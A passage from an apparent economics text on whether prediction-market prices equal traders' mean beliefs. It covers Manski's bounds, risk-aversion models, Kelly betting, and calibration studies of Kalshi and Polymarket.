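Even if an observer could infer each bettor's belief from her bets, a market price would still combine the bets of many people who disagree into one number. People usually interpret the price in a *prediction market*, an exchange for event contracts, as the market's probability of the event. Researchers at the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange that has offered contracts on US elections since 1988, interpreted their prices this way. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) asked what logical basis this had. The researchers had cited Friedrich Hayek's general argument that prices bring together information scattered among many people, but Manski found no formal account of how traders' beliefs produce a price.

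He and the economists who answered him mostly worked with a simplified market in which the event affects traders' wealth only through their contracts, a unit of money is worth the same to them whether or not the event happens, and each trader is too small to move the price. These assumptions rule out the problems caused by a single bettor's stakes and feelings, so any remaining gap between price and belief comes from how the market combines people's trades.

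### Risk-neutral traders with fixed budgets

In Manski's model, traders are risk-neutral and each has a fixed budget. A trader who thinks the event's probability is higher than the price π expects to profit on every contract, so she spends her whole budget on contracts. A trader who thinks the probability is lower than π spends his whole budget on the opposite contract, which costs 1 − π and pays 1 if the event does not occur.

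Let Y be all the money in the market, and let s be the share of it that belongs to traders whose belief exceeds π. These traders buy sY/π contracts on the event, and the others buy (1 − s)Y/(1 − π) contracts against it. Every contract on the event needs a matching contract against it, so

s/π = (1 − s)/(1 − π)

which gives s = π. The price equals the share of the money held by people who think the event is more likely than the price. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, it is also the share of *people* who think so.

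Manski applied his analysis to Saddam Hussein's fall. In late 2002 and early 2003, the online exchange Tradesports offered contracts that paid $1 if Saddam was no longer leader of Iraq by a given date. At the start of October 2002, the contract for June 2003 cost $0.75. On Manski's assumptions, 75% of traders thought the chance that he would be out by then was above 0.75 and 25% thought it was below, but we cannot tell from the price how far above or below.

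Suppose the first group put the chance barely above 0.75 and the second group put it at zero. The mean belief would then be 0.75 × 0.75, or about 0.56. If instead the first group were certain he would fall and the second put the chance just under 0.75, the mean would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.94. The mean can lie anywhere between these two values, or between π² and 2π − π² for a price π.

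The price is the midpoint of this interval, which is widest at a price of 0.50, where the mean belief could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75. At a price of 0.05, the mean belief must be between 0.0025 and 0.0975. Manski calls prices near 0 or 1 very informative for this reason, but a price of 0.05 is not informative enough for someone who needs to know whether the risk of a disaster is 1 in 400 or about 1 in 10.

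Manski's price also does not show how much traders disagree. The price could be 0.50 if everyone believes the chance is about 0.50, or if half the traders are almost certain the event will happen and half are almost certain it won't.

### Traders with logarithmic utility

A risk-neutral trader who believes an event has a probability of 0.76 will put her entire budget into a contract on it that costs 0.75. Few people bet like that. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) replied to Manski with a model in which traders decide how much to stake.

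Their basic case gives every trader logarithmic utility, so a unit of money is worth 1/W to someone with wealth W. A trader with wealth w and belief p buys x contracts at price π. She will have w + x(1 − π) if the event occurs and w − xπ if it doesn't. One more contract gains her 1 − π in the first case and costs her π in the second, so she stops buying when

p(1 − π)/(w + x(1 − π)) = (1 − p)π/(w − xπ)

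Solving for x gives

x = w × (p − π)/(π(1 − π))

If her belief p is below the price π, x is negative and she sells. A trader with wealth of 1,000 and a belief of 0.50 would buy about 417 contracts at 0.40, spending about 167, whereas Manski's trader would spend all 1,000.

Purchases and sales have to cancel out across the market, so the x's of all the traders add up to zero. Everyone faces the same π(1 − π), which drops out, and what remains is that the sum of w(p − π) is zero. Therefore

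π = (sum of w × p)/(sum of w)

The price is the wealth-weighted mean of traders' beliefs, or the unweighted mean if wealth is unrelated to belief. This result depends on demand being linear in the price, p, so that a buyer whose belief is 0.10 above the price exactly offsets an equally rich seller whose belief is 0.10 below it.

### Three prices from one set of beliefs

If traders have equal wealth and logarithmic utility, and their beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, the price is the mean belief, 0.25.

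With risk-neutral traders, the share whose belief exceeds π is (0.5 − π)/0.5, or 1 − 2π. Setting this equal to π gives a price of 1/3. The price can't stay at 0.25 because half the traders would be buyers, and at that price a unit of money buys four contracts on the event but only 1.33 against it. The sellers would run out of money before meeting the demand. An observer who applied Manski's bounds to the price of 0.33 would place the mean belief between 0.11 and 0.56.

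A third possibility is *exponential utility*, u(w) = −e^(−rw), under which a person takes the same size of bet however rich she is. Her demand is

x = (1/r) × [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(π/(1 − π))]

If all traders have the same r, the log-odds of the price equal the average of the traders' log-odds. In this example the average corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, so the price is 0.20. *Price Interpretability of Prediction Markets* (2022) gives a closely related result for traders with exponential utility who trade one after another with an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price. The price they settle on is the geometric mean of their beliefs.

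Now one more trader arrives. She believes the chance is 0.7 and holds half of all the money in the enlarged market.

| Traders' utility | Price without her | Price with her |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Logarithmic | 0.25 | 0.475 |
| Exponential, same r for everyone | 0.20 | about 0.20 |

The logarithmic price is 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.475. If there are many other traders, the mean belief by headcount is still about 0.25, and nearly 95% of the people in the market think the event is less likely than the price. The exponential price barely moves because her fortune doesn't lead her to bet more than anyone else. (The table assumes that she takes the price as given. A trader with half the money would probably notice that her own buying raises the price, and with logarithmic utility she would buy less than the formula implies, leaving the price below 0.475.)

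Lower risk aversion can give a trader's belief more weight in the price, just as greater wealth can. He and Treich (2017), in *Prediction Market Bias under Risk Aversion and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, consider two traders with exponential utility and beliefs of 0.1 and 0.9, so the mean belief is 0.50. If the optimist is three times as risk-averse as the pessimist, the price is 0.25. If the ratio is reversed, the price is 0.75.

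### How far other attitudes to risk move the price

He and Treich prove that if traders are equally rich and share the same utility function, logarithmic utility is the only kind for which the price equals the mean belief for every distribution of beliefs. Suppose beliefs differ only slightly and the price equals their mean. A trader whose belief equals the mean wants no contracts. If demand is not linear in belief, traders slightly above the mean buy more or less than those slightly below it sell, so the price must move away from the mean. For demand to be linear in belief at every price and wealth, the reciprocal of marginal utility, 1/u'(w), must be linear in wealth w, which gives logarithmic utility.

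Other utility functions can still give the right price for particular beliefs. If beliefs are symmetric around one half, the two outcomes are mirror images, so the price is 0.50 with any utility function that leads to a single market price.

When a prediction-market price differs from traders' mean belief, the direction of the difference often depends on their relative risk aversion, γ. Gjerstad's *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium* (2004) showed that when beliefs are spread symmetrically around their mean, traders with γ above 1 push the price further from one half than the mean belief, while traders with γ between 1/2 and 1 pull it towards one half, as risk-neutral traders do. Xue-Zhong He and Nicolas Treich proved a general version. If mean beliefs are accurate, γ below 1 could therefore produce the favourite-longshot bias, in which unlikely outcomes cost too much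 and likely ones too little relative to how often they occur.

Whether the price is closer to one half than the mean belief depends partly on whether beliefs are symmetric. He and Treich give an example with γ = 1/2 in which three quarters of traders put the probability at 0.1 and a quarter put it at 0.9. The mean belief is 0.30 and the price is 0.272, so the price is further from one half than the mean.

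In Gjerstad's illustration of Manski's bounds, a price of 0.40 is consistent with a mean belief of about 0.64 or 0.16, but only if traders fall into two camps, one of them almost certain of the outcome. He considers it more plausible that beliefs cluster around a single peak. If beliefs have a smooth, single-peaked distribution 0.6 to 0.8 wide, the price stays within 0.008 of the mean belief for γ between 0.68 and 0.97, the range that Hansen and Kenneth Singleton estimated in 1982.

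Wolfers and Zitzewitz report similar calibrations, in which the price is usually within one percentage point of the mean belief when beliefs span 10 points. Doubling the span widens the gap, but the gap remains small for ordinary levels of risk aversion. It is largest when traders are risk-neutral or when the price is close to 0 or 1.

On the eve of the 2004 election, the Tradesports contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 0.55, and about 62% of people polled thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed that traders' beliefs had the same distribution as the public's and that this distribution had one of three standard shapes. For each shape and level of risk aversion, they found the distribution that matched both the price and the poll result, then calculated its mean.

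| Traders' utility | Normal | Beta | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, fixed bets | 0.578 | 0.571 | 0.586 |
| γ = 1/3 | 0.560 | 0.558 | 0.575 |
| Logarithmic, γ = 1 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.550 |
| γ = 3 | 0.546 | 0.547 | 0.549 |
| γ = 20 | 0.544 | 0.546 | 0.548 |

With two more utility functions included, the implied mean beliefs range from 0.542 to 0.586, all close to the price of 0.55. Manski's bounds at that price are 0.30 and 0.80. Most of the narrowing comes from assuming that the distribution of beliefs has a smooth shape. If traders are risk-neutral and the poll is accurate, 55% of them have beliefs above 0.55, 7% are between 0.50 and 0.55, and 38% are at 0.50 or below. Without an assumption about shape, the mean could be anywhere from about 0.34 to 0.78. The example therefore does not refute Manski's bounds, but it shows that they allow beliefs much stranger than people probably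 have.

Direct evidence on beliefs is harder to find. Wolfers and Zitzewitz used a free contest in which an average of 1,320 players per game stated each American football team's chance of winning. Tradesports prices were close to the players' mean belief, and where they differed, the price was usually further from one half. A γ of 5 fitted these data best. They also used a survey that asked for the chance that a stock fund would rise by at least 10% in a year. They compared the answers with a contract price estimated from options, and a γ of 1 or 2 fitted best.

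Both comparisons are imperfect tests because the contestants and survey respondents were not the people trading. The stock comparison also assumes that investors' wealth does not depend on the stock market, which is implausible. Wolfers and Zitzewitz treat the figures only as evidence that moderate risk aversion fits the data better than Manski's model, not as reliable measures of risk aversion.

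These results apply to markets with two outcomes. With three or more, beliefs about one outcome can affect the price of another. Suppose two traders with exponential utility both give candidate A a 50% chance. One gives B 10% and C 40%, and the other gives B 40% and C 10%. Under He and Treich's formula, the price of A is 0.556 if the market sells a separate contract on each candidate, but 0.50 if people can only bet on whether A wins. With logarithmic utility, the price would be 0.50 in both cases.

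### Whose money sets the price

If wealth and belief go together, He and Treich show that the logarithmic price equals

mean belief + (covariance of belief and wealth)/(mean wealth)

The covariance is positive if richer traders tend to think the event is more likely. In the worked example it adds 0.225 to the mean of 0.25. Manski's bounds still hold, but for the mean belief per dollar instead of per person.

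Money in real prediction markets is very unevenly distributed. *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the top 1% of wallets on Polymarket, a large exchange that uses cryptocurrency, made up 79.2% of financial participation. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (Crane and Strumpf, 2026) found that traders who made more than 100 trades accounted for 93% of the volume on Kalshi, a federally regulated US exchange, in the last month before the 2024 US election. Volume somewhat exaggerates these traders' weight, because they can buy and sell with the same money many times, but the mean belief of all account holders would still clearly be a poor guide to the average belief reflected in the price.

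Crane and Strumpf found that casual traders' bets tended to follow the politics of the places where they lived, while the bets of traders with more than 100 trades did not. This is evidence that political preferences among the many small traders had little effect on the price. We can't tell from it what the heavy traders believed, since most of their volume came from those who held positions on both sides of a contract.

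Wolfers and Zitzewitz suggest that weighting traders' beliefs by wealth may improve forecasts if people with a record of good judgment become richer. However, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) finds that larger positions in Kalshi's political contracts are associated with prices further from the truth.

Some exchanges limit how much each person can stake. PredictIt, a US exchange for political contracts, had a limit of $850 per contract in 2016. Crane and Strumpf point out that such a limit stops any trader from gaining much more weight in the price than the others. It probably also makes traders behave more like Manski's. Someone with savings of $50,000 has little reason to be cautious about $850, so she may stake the full amount whenever the price differs noticeably from her belief. With beliefs spread evenly from 0 to 0.5, that would produce a price of 0.33 instead of 0.25, and the rich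 newcomer would hardly change it. Manski's case, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz call a worst case, may therefore be a fair description of a market with tight limits. They also warn that prices may work less well where something constrains trading.

### When traders learn from the price

A trader who sees that the price differs from her belief may suspect, with good reason, that other people know something she doesn't. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, mention an online forecasting contest in which the simple average of all the entries beat 99.7% of the entrants.

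For Manski's traders, this kind of learning need not change the price. If each trader moves her belief part of the way towards the price, every belief stays on the same side of it. No one switches between buying and selling, so the price stays the same, although beliefs are now closer together.

Logarithmic traders respond to the size of the gap, so it matters who revises and by how much. Beygelzimer and colleagues work with the *Kelly rule*, a gambling strategy that makes wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. It tells a bettor to stake a fraction (p − π)/(1 − π) of her wealth on a contract she thinks is cheap, which is exactly what a trader with logarithmic utility does. Cautious gamblers often stake only a fixed part λ of that amount. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that this is the same as staking the full amount on a revised belief, λp + (1 − λ)π. The price becomes

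π = (sum of λ × w × p)/(sum of λ × w)

so a trader's weight is her wealth times her confidence in her own opinion. If λ is the same for everyone, it cancels and the price does not change. But suppose the rich newcomer in the worked example has a λ of 0.2, because she mostly trusts the market, and everyone else has a λ of 1. The price falls from 0.475 to 0.325. Her own belief was 0.70 before she looked at the price and is 0.40 afterwards. The price is the wealth-weighted mean of beliefs after learning, not before, and an observer who wants to know what "the traders believed" has to say at which point.

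At the extreme, λ is zero for everyone. Economic theory predicts something like this among fully rational traders who start from the same beliefs and differ only in their information. None of them would bet, because anyone willing to take the other side might know something they don't. People do bet, however, and Groeger (2016), in *The Informational Content of the Limit Order Book*, found little evidence that traders' beliefs converge. He also estimated the mean belief using traders' orders as well as the prices at which they traded, but the resulting range was too wide to rule out 0.5.

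### When winners gain weight

Wealth moves between traders when a contract pays out. A Kelly bettor who assigns the event probability p and trades at price π has her wealth multiplied by p/π if the event occurs and by (1 − p)/(1 − π) if it does not. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that this is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, with each trader's share of the wealth in place of the probability that she is right.

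In the worked example, the newcomer starts with half of the money and a belief of 0.7, and the price is 0.475. If the event occurs, her share of the money rises to 0.5 × 0.7/0.475, or about 0.74. Money also moves from the more pessimistic of the other traders to the more optimistic. If the same people then bet on a second event of the same kind with the same beliefs, the price will be about 0.60. If the first event had not occurred, it would be about 0.36. An observer might easily think that traders had learned something, but the price changed only because their wealth did.

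This process keeps the market from doing much worse than its best trader. Beygelzimer and colleagues measure errors by *log loss*, which is ln(1/p), where p is the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred. Over any sequence of events, the market's total log loss exceeds that of any given trader by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who starts with 1% of the wealth, the maximum difference is about 4.6, however many events there are.

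A prediction-market price can settle at the most accurate trader's belief and still be wrong. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, study repeated bets on an event with a fixed probability, among traders whose beliefs never change. If everyone follows the full Kelly rule, the trader with the most accurate belief eventually gets all the money, and the price settles at her belief. For example, if the true probability is 0.6 and two traders believe it is 0.3 and 0.8, the second trader wins and the price ends up at 0.8.

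In simulations by Kets and colleagues, when both traders stake only a hundredth of the Kelly amount, neither is driven out and the price averages about 0.6 in the long run. The pessimist tends to gain wealth when the price is above 0.6 and the optimist when it is below, which moves the price back toward 0.6. Very risk-averse traders produced the same result. This correction requires many repetitions and fixed beliefs, so it is more relevant to weekly sports betting than to a single election.

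### When many traders want insurance

All the results so far assume that the event matters to traders only through their contracts. He and Treich relax this by giving every trader the same stake Δ in the event, so that she has w if it does not occur and w + Δ if it does, apart from her bets. With logarithmic utility and a mean belief of m, the price is

π = w × m/(w + Δ × (1 − m))

If the event would make traders poorer, Δ is negative and the price is above the mean belief. With the figures from the slump example (w = 100, Δ = −50) and Ben's belief of 2/11 for everyone, the formula gives 4/13, the same risk-neutral probability as before. All the traders want to buy insurance and none wants to sell it, so the price rises until they no longer want to buy, and nobody ends up holding any.

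With a mean belief of 0.50 and an event that would cost everyone 2% of her wealth, the price is only 0.505.

Opposite stakes can also cancel out. He and Treich show that with logarithmic utility, the price again equals the mean belief if an election would enrich some traders and hurt others by the same amount on average, and these stakes are unrelated to their beliefs. Traders who would lose from a candidate's victory buy insurance from those who would gain. The price of a recession contract is more likely to differ from the mean belief than the price of an election contract, since few people gain from a recession.

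Crane and Strumpf report a possible case of individual hedging in the 2016 presidential market on PredictIt. Traders who had donated to Hillary Clinton made a larger share of their purchases on Donald Trump than otherwise similar traders did, by 31 percentage points. Crane and Strumpf interpret this as insurance against the outcome the donors feared. The bets alone cannot confirm this natural reading, because a Clinton donor who thought Trump's contract was too cheap would also have bought it. The $850 limit also kept any such insurance small.

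*The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* (2026) cautiously treats Kalshi prices for economic contracts as a combination of beliefs, information, risk preferences and the mechanics of trading. Fees, gaps between buying and selling prices, and out-of-date quotes can make a price differ from traders' beliefs even when nobody wants insurance.

### Does the price need to be anyone's belief?

In a 2004 Marginal Revolution blog post, *More on what Prediction Markets Mean*, the economist Alex Tabarrok agreed with Manski that the price is not the traders' mean belief, but thought nobody had claimed it was. In his view, advocates claim that the price is a good predictor of the event, perhaps the best one, and Manski had not shown that some other way of combining people's information predicts better.

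Tabarrok is right that a good forecast doesn't have to match anyone's belief. In the simulation with small bets, one trader believes the probability is 0.3 and the other believes it is 0.8, yet the price averages close to the true probability of 0.6. Conversely, a price that matches traders' beliefs perfectly is a poor forecast if those beliefs are wrong.

But Manski is less fair about what people had been claiming. He quotes a 2003 paper by Andrew Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, which states that markets "aggregate opinions" and give people an incentive to reveal their true beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz evidently thought the criticism applied to them, because they wrote their model to justify the 2003 statement.

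Manski argues that a price reveals little about the people trading without further assumptions about their money and attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz, Gjerstad, and He and Treich also study what a price reveals about traders, but with different assumptions. Tabarrok asks instead how well the price predicts the event, which one can check by comparing prices with outcomes, without knowing anything about the traders. The two questions have the same answer only under extra conditions. For example, Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a case in which each trader's belief is the truth plus random error and the errors average out, so the mean belief is also a good forecast.

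Surveys might measure beliefs better than market prices do. Manski recommends them because they can cover a random sample of the population, rather than only those who choose to trade, and because they show how much people disagree. He concedes that respondents usually have no money at stake and suggests paying them for accuracy with a scoring rule, but this would bring back the problem with Mr Smith.

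## What the accuracy record of prediction markets can separate

In 2025 and 2026, researchers compared prices with outcomes for hundreds of millions of trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. They found that prices on both exchanges are useful forecasts with systematic errors. Outcomes show how often events actually happen, which a price alone does not. But the errors alone don't show what traders believed, because mistaken belief is only one of several things that can push a price away from that frequency.

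### How a calibration test works

Prices around 0.30 are *calibrated* if 30% of the settled contracts that traded at that level paid out. If prices are perfectly calibrated at every level, plotting the share of contracts that paid out against the price gives a diagonal line. With a favourite-longshot bias, the line runs below the diagonal at low prices and above it at high ones.

Researchers often summarise the curve with a regression. One version, logistic recalibration, fits

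log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

Perfect calibration means a = 0 and b = 1. If a = 0 and b is above 1, the true chances are further from one half than the prices are. With b = 1.5, for instance, contracts priced at 0.70 pay out 78% of the time and contracts priced at 0.30 pay out 22%.

Chance limits what the test can detect. Among 300 perfectly calibrated contracts priced at 0.30, the share that pays out will typically differ from 30% by two or three percentage points, even if the events are unrelated. Thirty contracts on the same election, or a thousand trades in the same contract, provide much less evidence than the same number of unrelated ones because their outcomes are linked. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* accounted for this by grouping trades by event, which made its standard errors roughly 50 times as large as if every trade were independent.

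Calibration is also different from accuracy. Someone who forecasts 0.50 for every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone predict a toss. Prices usually become more accurate as an event approaches because news arrives, but they can still keep the same bias.

### Five explanations for one gap

Suppose that contracts at 0.05 pay out 3% of the time. Each of the following would be enough to produce that price.

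| Explanation | What would have to be true |
|---|---|
| Mistaken beliefs | Risk-neutral traders think the chance is 5% |
| Value of money | Traders know the chance is 3%, but money is worth 1.7 times as much to them if the event occurs |
| Enjoyment | Traders know the chance is 3% and get 2 cents' worth of fun from each contract |
| Fees | People who buy the opposite contract at 0.95 pay a fee of 2 cents |
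| Tied-up money | People who buy the opposite contract want a return of 2.1% for waiting |

The test gives one number, a gap of 2 cents, and any mixture of the five that adds up to 2 cents fits it. As in the slump example, an economist's assumptions about the traders determine whether she interprets the gap as a pricing kernel or as a mistake.

Outside information helps with some of the rows. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged a fee of 0.07 × π × (1 − π) for accepting an offer at price π, which is a third of a cent at a price of 0.05. If traders want 4% a year for tying up their money, a return of 2.1% compensates them for about six months, so waiting can't explain much in a market that settles tomorrow. Few traders have wealth that depends on a basketball game, apart from their bets on it, so most have little reason to insure against the result.

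A gap of zero is ambiguous too. Suppose all traders are like Ben, whose belief of 2/11 leads to a risk-neutral probability of 4/13. If slumps occur in four years out of thirteen, prices will pass the calibration test after adjusting for interest, even though every trader underestimates the risk by about two fifths.

### The longshot bias on Kalshi

*Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) tested Kalshi's prices from its opening in 2021 to April 2025. It kept contracts with at least $1,000 of trading, in markets that stayed open for at least a day, which left 46,282 contracts on 12,403 events. For each contract, it recorded the last price before the close and any available price from each earlier 24-hour period, up to ten days back. This gave 156,986 prices. Each buyer of a Yes contract trades with someone who in effect buys the matching No contract, so the count could be doubled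 to 313,972. The added prices contain no new information, and the paper left them out of its regressions.

Prices predicted outcomes well overall but showed a clear favourite-longshot bias. The regression implies that contracts at 0.05 paid out about 3.4% of the time and contracts at 0.95 about 96.5% of the time, with almost no error at 0.50. An error of 1.5 cents hardly matters to someone who wants a forecast, but it is about 30% of the price of a 5-cent contract. Across all contracts at 10 cents or less, the average loss after fees was more than 60%.

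Neither heavier trading nor larger individual trades removed the bias. The bias was weaker in early 2025 than in 2024. The average size of the error fell steadily as the close approached, but the final prices were still biased.

Kalshi's records also show who started each trade. A *maker* posts an offer and waits, and a *taker* accepts it. Takers lost 31.5% on the average contract and makers lost 9.6%, although makers who bought contracts at 50 cents or more gained 2.6%.

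Both sides can show average losses this large even though, before fees, every cent that one side loses goes to the other. The figures are averages of percentages, so they count a cheap contract as heavily as an expensive one. If a 5-cent contract pays out 3% of the time, its buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40%. The buyer of the opposite contract gains 2 cents on 95, or 2.1%. The average of those two percentages is about −19%. *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets* (Bartlett and O'Hara, 2026) avoids the problem by measuring profits in cents per contract.

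To explain the losses, Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which each trader buys one contract in whichever way offers her the highest expected profit, given her own belief. Traders with extreme beliefs expect a large profit, so they become takers, accepting the going price at once rather than risking a missed trade. Those with milder beliefs post a price better for themselves and wait. Takers do worse because they pay more for the contract and pay the fee.

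Disagreement alone, however, does not explain why makers lose money on longshots. If beliefs are right on average, the model predicts that makers profit at every price, and most of all on cheap contracts. Bürgi and colleagues therefore let the average belief lean towards one half:

average belief = p + β × (0.5 − p)

where p is the true probability. Values of β from 0.06 to 0.12 fitted the returns best. At their preferred value of 0.09, traders on average think that an event with a 5% chance has a 9% chance.

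They conclude that the data require some bias in beliefs, which is correct within their model. But the model assumes that traders are risk-neutral, don't enjoy betting, and all buy the same number of contracts, so little besides biased beliefs could move prices at both ends towards the middle. If traders spent a fixed budget instead, as in Manski's model, prices could show the same bias even if beliefs were right on average. The narrow range for β therefore measures how large the error in beliefs must be, assuming that such an error causes the bias in prices.

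Bürgi and colleagues also ask why nobody has competed away the makers' 2.6% profit on expensive contracts. Their answers include small markets, ignorance of the bias, and the possibility that the profit may be fair pay for risk, because the returns have a standard deviation of 33%. The risk explanation seems doubtful for most Kalshi events. If a contract is unrelated to a trader's other wealth, her marginal utility is the same whether or not it pays, so she should want at least a small amount of any such contract with a positive expected profit. Risk can deter her from buying a lot, but many small purchases of unrelated contracts would leave her with little risk.

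### Do makers earn a risk premium?

Bartlett and O'Hara examine makers' profits more closely in a paper written for a 2026 conference of the National Bureau of Economic Research. The paper covers 41.6 million Kalshi trades up to March 2026. Some were in contracts about a single company or person, such as whether Jeff Bezos would attend the Super Bowl, and the rest were in contracts about broad quantities such as inflation or the S&P 500.

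Insiders are a greater danger to makers in single-name contracts. In the Bezos market, for example, members of his stepson's fraternity traded on what they had heard about the family's plans. Makers still earned more on single-name markets than on broad ones, at 1.91 cents per contract compared with 0.82 cents, before fees and assuming they held every position until it settled. They won 63.4% of their single-name contracts, gaining 16.3 cents on each, and lost 23.1 cents on each of the rest.

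Bartlett and O'Hara attribute the profit to takers who are too fond of Yes. In single-name markets, Yes contracts paid out less often than their prices implied at every price level, not only among longshots. Takers bought Yes about 60% of the time, while only about 31% of these markets settled that way. (The second comparison is weak evidence by itself, because buying Yes at 0.10 is reasonable in a market that will probably settle No.)

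They call the excess a "behavioral surplus". They also note that someone who supplies a position she cannot hedge may earn a premium for holding the risk until the contract settles, as an insurer does. Any such premium would be part of the same 1.91 cents. Makers who mostly hold No contracts would collect it through overpriced Yes contracts, just as they collect the takers' mistakes. A large premium seems unlikely for contracts on who will attend the Super Bowl, since a maker can spread her money over thousands of equally trivial questions. It is more plausible for contracts on inflation or the stock market, where makers earned less.

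Inside information can also create a gap between price and frequency even if nobody is biased. Bartlett and O'Hara describe a model by the economist Hyun Song Shin, in which a monopoly bookmaker sets his odds to protect himself from customers who know the result. His odds show a favourite-longshot bias, although his customers have none. The model fits a traditional bookmaker better than Kalshi, whose makers compete with one another and cannot set odds in this way.

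*Are Prediction Market Prices Probabilities?* (Yang, 2026) proposes a pricing model intended to separate probability from risk premium, and reports a test on 290,730 contracts from six platforms. Any model that estimates a premium from the gap between prices and outcomes must assume something about traders' beliefs, because mistaken beliefs would produce the same gap.

### Politics, weather and sport

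If the bias came from one general cause, such as a human tendency to exaggerate small chances, it should look similar whatever people bet on. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* fitted the log-odds regression separately by subject, time left and size of trade, using 353 million trades in about 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket up to the end of 2025.

| Kalshi contracts | Slope b in the last 48 hours | Slope b more than a month ahead |
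|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.93 to 1.55 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 0.90 to 1.10 | 1.74 |
| Weather | 0.69 to 0.97 | 1.37 |

Political prices were too close to one half at nearly every horizon. A week before settlement, b was 1.83, so a contract at 0.70 would pay out about 83% of the time if a is near zero. Weather prices were too extreme in the last two days before settlement. Political prices on Polymarket were also too close to one half, with an average b of 1.45.

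Fees can't explain these differences. Kalshi's fee depends on a contract's price, not its subject, and averages 1.18 cents per contract for politics and 1.33 cents for sports. A general tendency to exaggerate small chances can't be the whole explanation either, because it would also affect weather contracts, unless weather traders are unusual.

Election results affect some traders' wealth, so demand for insurance could influence prices in political markets. But this demand raises the price of the outcome traders fear, so it makes favourites too cheap only if the feared outcome is usually the unlikely one.

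The size of the political bias is also somewhat uncertain. The Kalshi political trades came from only 850 events, and the main estimates give more weight to heavily traded contracts. If the favourites happened to win a few heavily traded elections, favourites would look underpriced even if every price had been right. Bürgi and colleagues, who gave each recorded price equal weight, found less bias in politics than in any other subject except entertainment. After accounting for uncertainty in the estimates, *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* attributes roughly half of the variation in b to noise.

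*Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays* (Moshrefi, 2026) examined how calibration changes during a single game, using 23 million Kalshi trades on the winners of basketball, baseball and ice hockey games between March and May 2026. Prices were close to perfectly calibrated from four hours to half an hour before the end of the game, but not in the last ten minutes, when hockey contracts at 10 to 40 cents almost never paid out.

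Moshrefi suggests that traders whose team is losing buy the other side as insurance. Those purchases would make the likely winner too expensive, but in these data it was too cheap.

The way the test sorts trades may explain the result instead. The test puts a trade in the last-ten-minutes group only if the game ends within ten minutes of the trade, which nobody knows at the time. Suppose a hockey team is a goal down near the end and its contract costs 0.20. If the team equalises, the game goes to overtime and may well last more than ten minutes longer, which would put the trade in another group. Most of the trades that stay in the group come from games without a comeback. Sorting trades by the time on the game clock would avoid this problem.

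### When the money arrives late

In 2025, Polymarket offered a contract on whether Jesus Christ would return that year. For months, the No contract traded at about 0.96, which seems to mean traders gave his return a 4% chance.

Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, have a more ordinary explanation. Polymarket keeps a buyer's money until the contract settles, and for much of its history it paid no interest in the meantime. Someone who bought No at 0.96 would earn about 4.2% by the end of the year. If she could earn that much elsewhere, she had no reason to pay more, even if she was certain of the outcome. Gebele and Matthes write the price as

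price = probability × D

where D is the value today of a dollar that arrives at settlement. The same price of 0.96 is therefore consistent with a range of beliefs.

| Return traders want for waiting | D | Implied chance that Jesus returns |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.000 | 4.0% |
| 2% | 0.980 | 2.1% |
| 3% | 0.971 | 1.1% |
| 4.2% | 0.960 | 0% |

The buyers of a Yes and a No contract together put up the dollar that one of them will receive, so if the No buyer pays only 0.96, the Yes buyer has to pay 0.04. Having to wait for the payout therefore makes near-certain contracts too cheap and longshots too expensive, which looks like a favourite-longshot bias. The wait does not explain why anyone would buy Yes at 0.04. Some buyers may have believed the event would happen, and others may have bought Yes as a joke or hoped to resell it at a higher price.

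To estimate D, Gebele and Matthes selected Polymarket contracts that had stayed at 0.90 or above for at least seven days without a large reversal later. They then took the highest prices at each distance from settlement, reasoning that these contracts involved the least doubt. The implied return averaged between 3% and 7% a year, depending on the cutoff they used for the highest prices. In the raw data, near-certain contracts were more underpriced the further they were from settlement. Dividing prices by D reduced this trend by 48% to 88%.

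Gebele and Matthes acknowledge that even the highest prices probably reflected some doubt, which would make the estimated return too high. Excluding contracts that later reversed also removes cases in which that doubt was justified, so the remaining contracts will tend to look too cheap, whatever the reason for their prices.

Comparing types of contract gives better evidence. In a race with five candidates, No contracts on four of them must pay at least $3 in total, because at most one of the four can win. In some such markets, Polymarket lets a trader exchange the four contracts for $3 in cash and a Yes contract on the fifth candidate. If the four have no real chance, the trader can get $3 immediately and wait only for the last dollar. With D = 0.96, the set is worth $3.96, or $0.99 per contract, whereas a No contract without this option is worth $0.96.

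Near-certain contracts in these markets traded closer to 1 than those in other markets, and closer still in races with more candidates. A conversion rule gives traders no reason to be more certain about the outcome, so the pattern suggests that waiting for the payout accounts for much of the discount. However, races with more candidates may also include more people with no chance of winning. Near-certain prices were also closer to 1 on Kalshi, where balances earn interest, but the two exchanges differ in many other ways.

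Waiting for the payout cannot explain much of the bias that Bürgi and colleagues found. Their prices came from the last ten days before closing and were off by about 1.5 cents at 5 and 95 cents. At 4% annual interest, a ten-day wait is worth about a tenth of a cent on the dollar.

### Too few recessions

Calibration tests have the least data on recessions and similar events, where the risk premium should be largest.

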